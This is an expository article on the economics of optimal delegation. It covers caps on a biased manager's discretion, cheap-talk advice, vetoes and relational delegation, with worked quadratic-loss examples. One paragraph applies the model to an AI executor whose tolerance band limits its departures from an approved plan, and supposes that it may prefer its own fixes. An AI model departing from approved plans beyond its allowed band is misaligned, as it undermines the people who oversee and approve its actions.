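# Optimal Delegation: How Much Discretion to Give an Informed Agent

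## The problem of an informed agent with its own preferences

In economic theory, optimal delegation is the problem of deciding which actions a principal should let an agent take. The principal has authority over the decision, but the agent knows more about the circumstances and has somewhat different preferences. The principal cannot observe the agent's information, does not pay the agent for choosing one action over another, and can control the agent only by fixing in advance which actions are allowed.

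Suppose a company's headquarters must decide how much to invest in a new market. The manager of the local division knows the demand and competition there, and so knows what size of project the market can bear. But managers tend to like large projects, since a bigger business can bring higher pay and promotion. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind. If headquarters lets the manager decide, the size of the project will reflect what the manager knows, but it will also be too large. If headquarters sets the size itself, it avoids the manager's bias but makes no use of the manager's knowledge. Giving the manager limited discretion reduces the effect of the bias, but also limits how far the decision can reflect what the manager knows.

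Asking the manager for the facts first does not solve this problem. Bengt Holmström, the economist who first posed the problem formally, had faced something similar in an early job as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company wanted a computer model of the whole group to help top management decide where to invest, and his task was to collect the data. Holmström recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that the factories wanted to know which numbers to feed into the model so that their own plans would get the money. After some months he recommended dropping the project, partly because of this gaming and partly because he thought good data would have been hard to get even from factories with the best of intentions.

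### The standard model

The model reduces the case to two numbers. The state, written θ, is the circumstance that determines the best action; here it is the size of project that the market warrants. The action, written a, is the size that the company actually builds. The principal's loss is

(a − θ)²

and the agent's loss is

(a − θ − b)².

The principal therefore wants a = θ, and the agent wants a = θ + b. The bias b is the gap between their preferred actions in the same state. Because losses grow with the square of the error, an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1, and a project that is too small causes the same loss as one that is too large by the same amount.

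Events run in this order:

1. The principal announces a permitted set, meaning the actions from which the agent may choose, and commits to it. (The literature also calls this the delegation set.)
2. The agent observes θ.
3. The agent takes whichever permitted action lies closest to θ + b.

The principal knows b and knows how likely each state is, but never observes θ.

The numerical example used throughout has θ uniform between 0 and 1, meaning every value is equally likely, and b = 0.1. If 1 stands for a project of $10 million, the manager always wants to spend $1 million more than headquarters would, given the same facts. A manager with full discretion builds θ + 0.1, so headquarters loses 0.1² = 0.01 in every state.

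Headquarters and the manager disagree about how much to spend, but both want a bigger project when the market warrants one. Discretion is valuable only because of this partial agreement. A manager who always wanted the largest possible project would choose the largest permitted size whatever the value of θ, and headquarters would do as well by setting that size itself.

Commitment requires headquarters to accept a project that it knows is the wrong size. When a manager with full discretion builds 0.6, headquarters can infer that the right size was 0.5, because the manager always adds 0.1. But it must let the 0.6 stand. A manager who expected headquarters to cut the project by 0.1 would have asked for 0.7, and subtracting 0.1 would no longer give the right size.

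### What the agent does under a limit

A permitted set can have any shape. It has a gap if a range of forbidden actions has permitted actions on both sides. For example, a rule that lets the manager build either nothing or anything from 0.3 to 0.8 has a gap between 0 and 0.3. In interval delegation, the permitted set has no gaps and is bounded by a floor (the lowest permitted action), a cap (the highest), or both.

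The agent's preferred action can fall exactly halfway between two permitted ones. Under the rule just described, this happens when θ = 0.05, because the manager then prefers 0.15, which is midway between 0 and 0.3. The usual convention is that the agent picks the action the principal prefers, in this case 0. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares Western work with a Russian research tradition that calls this convention the benevolence hypothesis. The convention has little effect here, since such ties have probability zero when θ is uniform.

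The most common limit is a cap. Suppose headquarters allows any project size up to 0.8. On a graph with the state θ on the horizontal axis and the action on the vertical axis, headquarters' ideal is the diagonal. The agent's choice runs parallel to the diagonal, 0.1 above it, until it reaches the cap at θ = 0.7, and is flat from there on. The flat part crosses the diagonal at θ = 0.8, and to the right of that point the project is smaller than headquarters would like.

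| State θ | Agent's preferred action | Action under a cap of 0.8 | Principal's loss with the cap | Principal's loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The cap changes nothing in states below 0.7. Between 0.7 and 0.9 it helps headquarters, because it causes a smaller error than the manager's overspending would have. Above 0.9 it hurts, and the harm grows quickly because the loss is the square of the error. Across all states, the gain and the harm cancel exactly, so headquarters loses 0.01 on average, the same as with no cap. A looser cap does better and a tighter one does worse.

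An AI executor, an AI system that carries out a plan someone else has approved, raises the same question when it meets circumstances the plan did not foresee. It then has information the approver lacks, and it may prefer to repair the plan differently than the approver would. Its tolerance band, the range of departures from the plan it may make without asking, is a permitted set. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same quadratic model to AI agents and interprets the cap as a limit on spending, tool use or authorization.

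### Why reports and responses come down to a permitted set

Instead of letting the manager choose from a range of sizes, headquarters could ask for a forecast and put it through a formula, require a business case and grade it, or hold several rounds of questions. But if no money changes hands, nobody checks the manager's answers, and headquarters has committed to a definite response to each answer, then every such scheme gives the same result as letting the manager choose from some permitted set.

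To see this, let M be the collection of reports that the agent can make, and let g(m) be the action that the principal has promised to take on receiving the report m. The agent knows the rule g. The agent's loss depends on the state and the action and on nothing else, so the agent cares about a report only for the action that it brings about. Now collect every action that some report can produce, and call the collection D:

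D = {g(m) : m in M}.

In state θ the agent sends a report that produces the action in D closest to θ + b. If the principal offered D as a permitted set instead of asking for reports, the agent would take the same action. This is true in every state, so each party has the same loss either way. Conversely, any permitted set is a reporting scheme in which the agent names an action from the set and the principal carries it out. The equivalence also holds with several rounds of questions, because the agent's complete plan of answers counts as one report.

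A reporting scheme restrains the agent only by putting some actions out of reach of every report. Suppose headquarters knows about the manager's bias and announces that it will approve 0.1 less than the manager requests. In state 0.5 the manager wants 0.6, asks for 0.7 and gets 0.6. The deduction changes the request but not the project. If the form does not accept requests above 1, however, the largest project the manager can obtain is 0.9, so the scheme amounts to a cap of 0.9. The factories at Ahlstrom behaved like this agent when they looked for the numbers that would produce the budgets they wanted, although many factories there drew on one pool of money and the model has a single agent.

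Ball and Gao (2023) state the equivalence in a footnote in *Benefiting from Bias*. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) start from it in *Optimal delegation*, where a principal who cannot promise payments that depend on the outcome can design only the set of decisions available to the agent.

The equivalence needs all of its conditions, and the condition on payments does the most work. With payments, each report brings about an action and a sum of money, and the principal can make large projects expensive. If the agent trades money against its own loss one for one, a charge of 2b per unit of action removes the problem altogether. The agent then minimises

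(a − θ − b)² + 2ba,

and the minimum is at a = θ, exactly what the principal wants. In the running example the charge would be 0.2 per unit.

Holmström tried a version of this at Ahlstrom, where he proposed that the factories pay for their borrowing at a price set partly by a market-like process. He considers the proposal a failure and now thinks that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided. He argues that firms measure performance poorly, so strong financial incentives push people toward whatever is measured, and firms rely on rules and restrictions instead. This argument is about directing employees' effort and bears only indirectly on drawing out what they know. It still gives a reason to study limits without payments, since firms commonly use limits.

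The equivalence also fails under verification, a costly check that shows the principal the true state. The principal's response can then depend on the true state as well as the report, so the actions available to the agent can differ from state to state. Without commitment, there is no fixed rule g, because the principal reads each report and then chooses whatever action looks best.

The remaining condition is that the principal respond to each report with a definite action. A principal could instead respond with a lottery, and *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) allows for this by modelling delegation as a mechanism that assigns a lottery over actions to each reported state. Under squared losses, the agent's expected loss from a lottery is the squared error of its average plus its variance, so the principal can use risk to discourage certain reports, much as a payment would.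 Unlike a payment, however, the added risk benefits no one, and the principal bears the same variance. Ball and Gao cite a 2009 result by Kováč and Mylovanov that gives conditions under which lotteries cannot improve on a fixed set of permitted actions, and the running example meets them. Lotteries do help in the problem that He and colleagues study, where the principal knows nothing about how likely the different states are and wants to minimize the loss in the worst state.

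### Where the formulation comes from

Holmström asked how much discretion to give a decision-maker who is better informed but possibly biased, first in his doctoral thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations* (Stanford, 1977), and again in a 1984 chapter, *On The Theory of Delegation*, which had circulated earlier as a Northwestern University discussion paper. For the setting of the running example, with uniform states, squared losses and a constant bias, he proved that the best permitted set is an interval.

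Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the bias vary with the state and identified the decision rules that an informed agent will reliably follow. When the principal and agent disagree enough, the best rule is discontinuous. As the state rises, the action jumps across a gap in the permitted set. They also found that, with enough disagreement, an uninformed principal gains from consulting the agent while the agent loses, whether or not the principal can commit to a rule. Optimal delegation minimizes only the principal's loss, so an optimal permitted set may leave the agent worse off than if it had never been consulted.

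## Choosing between keeping the decision, taking advice and delegating

Headquarters has to settle who chooses the project size before it sets any limit. It can choose without consulting the manager, ask for the manager's view and then choose, or let the manager choose freely.

If headquarters decides alone in the running example, its best choice is 0.5, the average state, and its expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. If it gives the manager full discretion, its loss is b², here 0.01. Full discretion is better as long as b² is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. The right project size can be anywhere up to $10 million, so the manager would have to overspend by almost $3 million before headquarters did better by deciding without the manager's information.

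The comparison also depends on how much headquarters already knows. Suppose it can narrow the right size down to a range 0.3 wide. If it decides alone, it loses 0.3²/12 = 0.0075, less than the 0.01 it would lose through the manager's overspending. Headquarters might therefore do better to give the same manager discretion over an unfamiliar market but not over a familiar one.

### What a biased adviser can convey

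The loss from taking advice is harder to work out, because what the manager reports depends on what headquarters will do with the report. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved this problem for advice that is free to give and impossible to check, which economists call cheap talk. Headquarters makes no promise about how it will respond, and takes whatever action looks best after hearing the message.

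Exact reports cannot survive under these conditions, because the manager would pad its preferred size by whatever deduction it expected.

Rough reports can be credible because they don't let the manager exaggerate slightly. Suppose the manager can report only "small" or "large", and headquarters responds with a project of size 0.15 or 0.65. In state 0.2 the manager prefers a size of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it reports "small". The manager is indifferent in state 0.3, where its preferred size of 0.4 is midway between the two projects, and reports "large" in every higher state. Headquarters therefore learns only whether θ is below or above 0.3. Its responses are the best it can make because 0.15 and 0.65 are the midpoints of those two ranges.

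Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. The possible states divide into intervals, and the adviser reveals only which interval contains the true one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives the cut-offs for the uniform case from the adviser's indifference at each boundary:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each interval is thus longer than the one below it by 4b. An adviser who always wants more is less believable when asking for a lot, so reports of high states are the vaguest. Since the intervals must fit between 0 and 1, N different messages are possible only if

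2bN(N − 1) < 1.

Two messages require a bias below 0.25, three a bias below 0.083, and four a bias below 0.042. Within each interval headquarters loses the variance of the state, and adding these up gives an expected loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With b = 0.1, only two messages are possible, and the loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Advice removes more than half of the loss from deciding alone, but the remaining loss is still about three times the loss under full discretion.

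| Bias b | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

These are the best cases for advice. There is always another equilibrium in which the manager's messages carry no information and headquarters ignores them. Wolitzky notes that in the quadratic model both parties prefer the most informative equilibrium, which is one reason to expect them to settle on it.

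The manager also has reason to dislike the arrangement. Under advice, the average project size is 0.5, the same as when headquarters decides alone, because headquarters corrects for the manager's bias on average. The manager's preference for larger projects therefore doesn't make them larger on average, and it makes the manager's advice less believable.

### When delegation beats advice

In the uniform example, full discretion beats advice at every bias where advice conveys any information. With two or more messages, the second term of the loss formula is at least b², which is the loss under full discretion, and the first term adds to it. Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that the principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with it, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's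 uncertainty.

This is because the two losses shrink at different rates as the bias b falls. Under full discretion, a slightly biased agent makes only slightly wrong decisions, and the loss is b². Advice can be quite vague even when the bias is slight, because the number of messages grows only slowly as the bias falls. For small biases, the loss from the most informative advice is therefore roughly b/3. Halving a small bias halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from discretion to a quarter.

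The result depends on the principal knowing the agent's bias. If the size or direction of that bias depends on facts that only the agent sees, advice can become more informative, and either delegation or advice can be better. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, review this exception and several others. Advice can also be better when the adviser is only partly informed, when the principal has private information, or when the adviser dislikes lying. Delegation loses its advantage over advice when the only options are to accept or reject a project, because a principal who follows the agent's recommendation then gets exactly what the agent would have chosen with full authority.

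Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a case of the first kind in the laboratory. The principal had three projects to choose from, and only the agent saw which of four states held. In three states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the principal earned 120 from project A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the agent earned 10, 80 and 120. The experimenters varied how likely this conflict was. Principals could keep the decision and hear a message from the agent, or delegate and choose which projects to allow.

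Principals who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when conflict was more likely, as theory predicts. But the choice between advice and delegation showed no significant steady relationship with the likelihood of conflict, and principals often kept the decision. Keeping it may have been reasonable, since agents almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly in the conflict state. Messages carried more information than the simplest equilibria predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of trusting principals could explain this, because strategic agents then have a reason to keep their messages informative.

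That explanation is less convincing for an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim (2012), where many principals did not delegate even in a game in which delegation was clearly better for them. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected agents to be less strategic, and so more forthcoming, than the theory assumes.

### Putting someone in between

A principal can also delegate the decision to a third person whose preferences lie between its own and the agent's. Dessein identified cases in which such an intermediary is the best choice. The intermediary makes less biased decisions than the agent would. The agent also tells the intermediary more than it would tell the principal, because its preferences are closer to the intermediary's.

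In the uniform case, an intermediary can improve on full discretion only if the manager's bias exceeds 1/6, so none helps when the bias is 0.1. Suppose instead that the manager's bias is 0.25. Direct advice then conveys nothing, and headquarters loses 0.0625 under full discretion. An intermediary with a bias of 0.125 can get the manager to send one of two messages. Headquarters then loses about 0.036 because the advice is vague and 0.016 because of the intermediary's own bias, or 0.052 in all.

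A third party can instead relay the advice and leave the decision with the principal. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that even random transmission errors can make both sides better off. In their construction, nearly all garbled messages look like reports of a low state. Headquarters therefore allows for error when it gets a low report and chooses a somewhat larger project, which makes the manager more willing to report a low state truthfully.

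A noisy channel or neutral mediator can at best reduce the loss to b(1 − b)/3. In the running example this is 0.030, only slightly below the 0.031 from direct advice. When the bias is above 0.25, this loss is also lower than that of full discretion. At a bias of 0.27, it is about 0.066, compared with 0.073. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that advice through a mediator with its own interests can also be better than delegation. For some biases, a minister does better by listening to a junior official through a senior one biased in the opposite direction than by delegating.

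### Keeping a veto

Dessein found that when headquarters lets the manager propose a project, keeping the right to reject it typically makes headquarters worse off unless the conflict of interest between them is extreme.

Suppose headquarters builds a standard project of size 0.5 whenever it rejects a proposal. In state 0.55 the manager wants 0.65. If the manager proposes 0.65, headquarters can infer the state and will reject the proposal, since 0.5 is only 0.05 from the right size and 0.65 is 0.1 away. The manager would do better to propose 0.75, which headquarters would approve if it took the proposal to mean a state of 0.65. But then proposals no longer reveal the state, and headquarters loses information in the states where it is most tempted to use its veto.

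Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates Dessein's result for uniform states and a fixed default p₀, the action that follows a rejection. Full delegation is strictly better whenever

b ≤ (1 − p₀)/3.

With a default of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.167, so headquarters should give up its veto over a manager with a bias of 0.1. If the bias is above the threshold, keeping the veto is better, provided the principal is not too risk-averse.

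Mylovanov's contribution was to let the principal choose the default. Suppose headquarters announces that it will build 0.9 if it rejects a proposal. In state 0.5 the manager proposes 0.6. Headquarters knows this is 0.1 too large, but it approves because 0.9 would be 0.4 too large. Headquarters rejects any proposal above 0.9, so in high states the manager gets 0.9. This gives the same outcome as a cap of 0.9, which is slightly better for headquarters than full discretion. More generally, Mylovanov proved that when the agent's bias always has the same sign, a veto with the right default can reproduce the outcome of any permitted set.

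The veto works here because headquarters dislikes the default. If headquarters could also substitute 0.5 after a rejection, it would do so as soon as the manager proposed 0.6, and the manager would stop making honest proposals. The principal still has to commit to the default, but it no longer has to list every permitted action in advance or promise to approve proposals it would rather reject. However, the arrangement usually has several equilibria, so the parties may not end up in the one the principal intended.

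These models assume that the agent always brings a proposal. Marino (2007) found in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if the veto stops the agent from proposing low-quality projects.

The reason for granting discretion changes when the other party holds the veto. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) considers a proposer, such as a legislature, that needs the approval of someone whose preferences it does not know, such as a president. The proposer does not need the other party's expertise, but offers a range of options to lower the risk of a veto. It therefore offers less discretion when the two are more likely to agree, whereas in Holmström's problem a more closely aligned agent gets more discretion, at least when the permitted set is an interval.

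### Delegation that the principal can take back

The case for full discretion assumed that headquarters lets the manager's decision stand. But headquarters usually has the legal right to overrule the manager, and it will be tempted to, since the manager's choice reveals what the manager knows. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) describe decision rights inside firms as "loaned, not owned". In their account, delegation is an informal promise that headquarters keeps because breaking it would damage future dealings with subordinates.

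Alonso and Matouschek (2004) modelled such promises in *Relational Delegation*. A long-lived principal faces a new agent each period. The agent recommends a project, the principal decides, and afterwards everyone learns what the state was. If the principal breaks its promise, later agents stop trusting it and give only the vague advice that Crawford and Sobel described.

The running example shows how much patience this requires. By overruling the manager once, headquarters saves 0.01. In every later period it then loses 0.031 instead of 0.01. Let δ be the weight that headquarters puts on a loss one period ahead, relative to the same loss today. It keeps its promise if

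0.01 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (0.031 − 0.01),

which requires δ to be at least about 0.32. With a bias of 0.2 the requirement rises to about 0.66, because overruling saves four times as much, while the discretion that headquarters would forfeit is worth the same. Promises of discretion are therefore easiest to keep with the agents whose bias is small.

A less patient principal can still promise the manager a limited choice of projects. Suppose δ is 0.2, too low to sustain full discretion. Headquarters could offer two projects, 0.19 and 0.69, instead of the 0.15 and 0.65 it would choose after plain advice. Each is 0.02 larger than headquarters would prefer after hearing the recommendation, so overruling the manager would reduce its loss by only 0.0004. The manager now accepts the smaller project in more states, so the two messages divide the states more evenly and the average loss falls from 0.031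 to about 0.028. Alonso and Matouschek call this menu delegation.

They found that it is never best for the principal to promise complete delegation. When the agent's bias is small, and for almost all common distributions, the principal does best to approve recommendations up to a threshold and impose its own choice above it. Outsourcing the decision, so that the principal cannot overrule it, can be optimal only if the principal is too impatient for its promises to be believed.

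## Setting a single limit

Headquarters can limit an upward-biased manager with a cap, but the cap of 0.8 in the running example was too tight to help. To find the best cap, headquarters can consider what happens when it moves the cap slightly.

### Deriving the best cap

Suppose headquarters raises a cap c by a small amount. Nothing changes in states where the manager already wants less than c. The cap binds only in states above c − b, and in all of these the project grows by the same amount. This helps headquarters in states above c, where the capped project was too small. It hurts in states between c − b and c, where the project was already too large. Under squared losses, the benefit or harm in each state is proportional to the error there, so headquarters stops gaining when the errors average out to zero. This happens at

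c = E[θ | θ ≥ c − b].

The right-hand side is the average state among those in which the cap binds. Headquarters' best action in each state θ is θ itself, so the cap should equal the average best action over those states.

A cap of 0.8 binds in states above 0.7. The average of those states is 0.85, so the cap is too low. A cap of 1 binds in states above 0.9, where the average is 0.95, so it is too high. A cap of 0.9 binds above 0.8, where the average is exactly 0.9. For uniform states in general, the average of the states above c − b is (c − b + 1)/2, and setting this equal to c gives

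c = 1 − b.

To find the expected loss, split the states at 1 − 2b, where this cap starts to bind. Below that point the manager builds what it likes and headquarters loses b². Above it, headquarters gets a fixed project that sits in the middle of a range of states 2b wide, so it loses the variance of the state within that range, (2b)²/12 = b²/3. Weighting each loss by its probability gives

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³.

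| Bias b | Best cap | Share of states with discretion | Loss with best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed action of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.1, giving the manager full discretion cuts the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0100, and adding the best cap lowers it only to 0.0087. The cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss under full discretion, so it matters less as the bias b gets smaller.

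When the manager's bias is 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than a fixed project of 0.5, but discretion up to 0.7 is much better than either. Headquarters should therefore keep the decision from a manager with a bias above 0.29 only if it cannot cap the manager's choice. If it can, delegating is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5.

At a bias of 0.5, discretion is worthless. The manager wants a project of at least 0.5 even when the right size is zero, so under a cap of 0.5 the manager would build a project of 0.5 in every state. Headquarters would choose the same size on its own.

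Headquarters would gain nothing by adding a floor, because the manager's projects in low states are already too large and a floor could only make them larger.

A cap that is too low does more damage than one that is too high by the same amount. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 1.1 never binds, and it raises headquarters' loss by 0.0013 compared with the best cap of 0.9. A cap of 0.7 raises the loss by 0.0067, five times as much. This is because a low cap causes large errors in the highest states, whereas a high cap only allows overspending of 0.1. Headquarters therefore has some reason to set the cap a little high if it is unsure of the best level.

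Ball and Gao show that the rule for placing the cap also holds when the bias varies with the state and for a wider class of losses than squared losses, under conditions that make a cap the best kind of limit. The best cap is still the action that the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap binds.

This also means that headquarters has no reason to overrule a manager who chooses a project at the cap. When the manager chooses 0.9, headquarters learns only that the state is above 0.8, and 0.9 is the right size given that information. Headquarters needs to commit only to accepting smaller projects, because those reveal the state exactly.

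### When to give more discretion

A manager whose preferences are closer to those of headquarters should get a higher cap. This follows from c = 1 − b in the uniform case, but the reason is more general. A manager with a bias of 0.1 reaches a cap of 0.9 in every state above 0.8. With a bias of 0.05, the manager reaches it only in states above 0.85. The average of those states is higher than 0.9, so headquarters should raise the cap.

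Alonso and Matouschek prove that a larger bias lowers the best cap when the bias is the same in every state and the distribution of states makes a cap the best kind of limit. They also show that if a cap is the best kind of limit for a given bias, it remains so for any smaller one. Ball and Gao extend the first result to a bias that varies with the state, showing that the best cap falls if the bias increases in every state.

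Both results assume a continuous range of states. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that with finitely many states and an intermediate bias, small changes in the bias can have the opposite effect. Suppose the right project size is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the manager's bias is 0.6. If headquarters permits only those two sizes, the manager builds 1 in both states, because its preferred size in the low state is 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0. Headquarters does better to permit 0.1 and 1.1. The manager is then indifferent in the low state, and by the usual convention it builds the smaller project. With a bias of 0.7, the best sizes to permit are 0.2 and 1.2. The more biased manager gets a higher cap because the large project must not tempt it in the low state. Anesi and Seidmann also show that as the number of states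 grows, the best permitted set approaches the one in Holmström's model.

The effect of uncertainty about the state is less clear-cut. If the states are uniform over a range of width w and the manager's bias is b, the best cap is b below the top of the range. The manager then has discretion in a share 1 − 2b/w of the states, so a wider range means more discretion. With a bias of 0.1, the share is one-third when the range is 0.3 wide and 80 percent when it is 1 wide. Similarly, if the states are normally distributed with a fixed average, a larger variance always raises the cap.

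Some discretion is useful even in the narrower range, where the right size lies between 0.35 and 0.65. Deciding alone is better than full discretion there, but a cap is better than either. The best cap is 0.55, which gives a loss of about 0.0056, compared with 0.0075 when headquarters decides alone.

But Alonso and Matouschek show that more uncertainty, in the sense of a more spread-out distribution of states with the same average, can raise or lower the best cap. In the uniform example, suppose that the states between 0.57 and 0.67 become impossible, and that half of their probability moves to a state of 0.42 and half to a state of 0.82. The average is the same and the spread is larger. However, a state of 0.82 is now more likely, which lowers the average of the states above 0.8, and the best cap falls from 0.9 to about 0.88. Extra uncertainty raises the cap only if it raises the average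 of the states in which the cap binds.

For the same reason, a large change in the likelihood of low states may hardly move the cap. Alonso and Matouschek use a truncated exponential distribution, in which high states are less likely than low ones. If the scale of the distribution is 0.2, the average state is only 0.19, compared with 0.5 in the uniform case, but the best cap with a bias of 0.1 is still 0.85. A larger scale makes high states more common and raises the cap toward 0.9. Alonso and Matouschek therefore predict that firms in booming markets will delegate decisions up to a threshold more often than firms in depressed markets, where headquarters will more often decide alone. They do not test this prediction.

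An agent who can walk away should also get more discretion. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) studies a regulator that knows the demand for a monopolist's product but not the cost of making it. The regulator wants the price to equal the cost, and the monopolist wants a higher price. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator's best rule is a price cap.

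The best price cap is higher if the monopolist can shut down. Lowering the cap brings the price closer to cost when the monopolist's cost is somewhat below the cap. But if the monopolist has to keep operating, a lower cap also pushes the price further below cost when the cost is high, which wastes some of the gains from trade. If the monopolist can leave the market, it does so once the cap is below its cost, and all of those gains are lost. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* has a related result for the standard model with a constant bias. For a broad family of distributions that includes the uniform, the principal permits a larger set of actions when the agent has better outside options.

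### When a cap beats every other permitted set

So far headquarters has chosen only among caps. It could also leave a gap below the cap, for example by allowing projects up to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9. Whether such a gap helps depends on how likely each state is.

With a bias of 0.1, the manager wants 0.45 in state 0.35. Because of the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, it builds 0.4 instead, so the error falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and headquarters' squared loss falls by 0.0075. In state 0.45, the manager wants 0.55 but builds 0.6, so the error rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and the loss rises by 0.0125. If all states are equally likely, rounding down in some states and up in others leaves the average error unchanged but makes the errors more variable. This raises the average squared loss, so headquarters gains by closing the gap.

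A gap can be worthwhile only if the states in which the manager rounds down are sufficiently more likely than those in which it rounds up. In the pair just described, state 0.35 would have to be at least 1.67 times as likely as state 0.45. Adding up the effects over every state that a narrow gap touches gives a general test. Let F(θ) be the probability that the state is θ or lower, and let f(θ) be the density, which measures how likely states close to θ are. Closing gaps always helps if

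F(θ) + b f(θ)

never decreases as θ rises. Alonso and Matouschek prove that when this sum rises throughout, a cap beats every other permitted set.

Ball and Gao write the condition as a limit on how fast the density falls:

f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b.

The density must therefore not fall by more than a factor of about 2.7 over a distance equal to the bias. A uniform density never falls, so it meets the condition at any bias. The condition is easy to meet when the bias is small, because the density can fall only a little over a short distance. This is why Alonso and Matouschek found that a threshold is best for small biases, whatever the distribution of states, as long as it is smooth.

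If F(θ) + b f(θ) instead decreases over the whole range of states, headquarters should give the manager no discretion. In the exponential example, this happens when the bias is larger than the scale of the distribution. Suppose the scale is 0.05 and the bias is 0.1. Headquarters knows that the right project is almost certainly small, and a fixed project of 0.05 loses only about 0.0025. The manager would always want to build at least 0.1. The manager knows the right size exactly, but headquarters can't use that knowledge just by limiting what the manager may build.

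A cap can still be best when the condition holds in only some states, as it does for many distributions. Suppose the states follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the bias is 0.1. The density then falls too quickly only in states above 0.9. The best cap is about 0.83 and binds in every state above 0.73, so the manager has no discretion in the states where the condition fails. Kováč and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, use a version of the condition that, according to Ball and Gao, needs to hold only where the agent's preferred action lies within the best interval. Kováč and Mylovanov proved that under this version, with squared losses, lotteries cannot beat the best interval either.

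The condition on F(θ) + b f(θ) applies to a bias that is the same in every state. Managers' biases may vary, for instance if they care most about size when the market is good. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek kept squared losses but let the bias vary with the state in any way. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be the best permitted set, and showed that this condition holds when the parties' preferences are close enough. They also characterized the best set when it is not an interval, and worked out when discretion has any value.

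In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) gave sufficient conditions for an interval to be best under preferences much more general than squared losses, and identified a family of preferences for which those conditions are also necessary. They also gave conditions under which a plain interval is still best when the principal can discourage exaggeration by imposing pure waste, such as pointless paperwork for anyone who wants a large project.

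Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk reached similar conditions by a different method. They showed that choosing what an agent may do is mathematically equivalent to choosing what an agent may know. For example, a school that decides how finely to grade its students is deciding how much employers learn about them. If it gives a range of students the same grade, employers treat them all alike. Actions in the delegation problem correspond to students in the grading problem, and a gap in the permitted set corresponds to a single grade that covers a range of students.

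The grading problem has a well-known solution when the school's payoff depends only on the employer's estimate of a student's ability. Finer grades spread these estimates out, which raises the school's average payoff wherever the payoff curve bends upward. In the grading problem equivalent to delegation with squared losses and a constant bias, the slope of that curve is F(θ) + b f(θ). The curve bends upward exactly where this sum is increasing, so the condition for fine grading is the same as that for leaving no gap.

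Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also used this approach to find conditions under which the best set is a single interval, which require less smoothness than Amador and Bagwell's, and new conditions under which it is two intervals with a gap between them. The version they published in 2025 extends the equivalence to lotteries.

In *Generalized Delegation*, Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) cover intervals and other permitted sets with one theorem. They consider rules that divide the states into finitely many ranges. In some ranges the agent takes its preferred action, which rises with the state. In others the action stays flat and then may jump. A cap produces a rising range followed by a flat one, and a short menu of fixed options produces only flat ranges.

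To use the theorem, a principal proposes a rule of this kind and checks whether it meets the theorem's conditions. If it does, no other set of permitted actions does better. Amador and Bagwell's conditions for intervals are a special case, and so are older results for a menu of two actions. The theorem also covers some preferences that the grading equivalence does not. But it only checks a proposed rule, so a principal who has no idea what the best set looks like still has to come up with one to test.

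### Tariff caps

Amador and Bagwell applied their results to trade agreements. For most goods, members of the World Trade Organization promise not to charge a tariff above a maximum, called the bound rate, but remain free to charge less.

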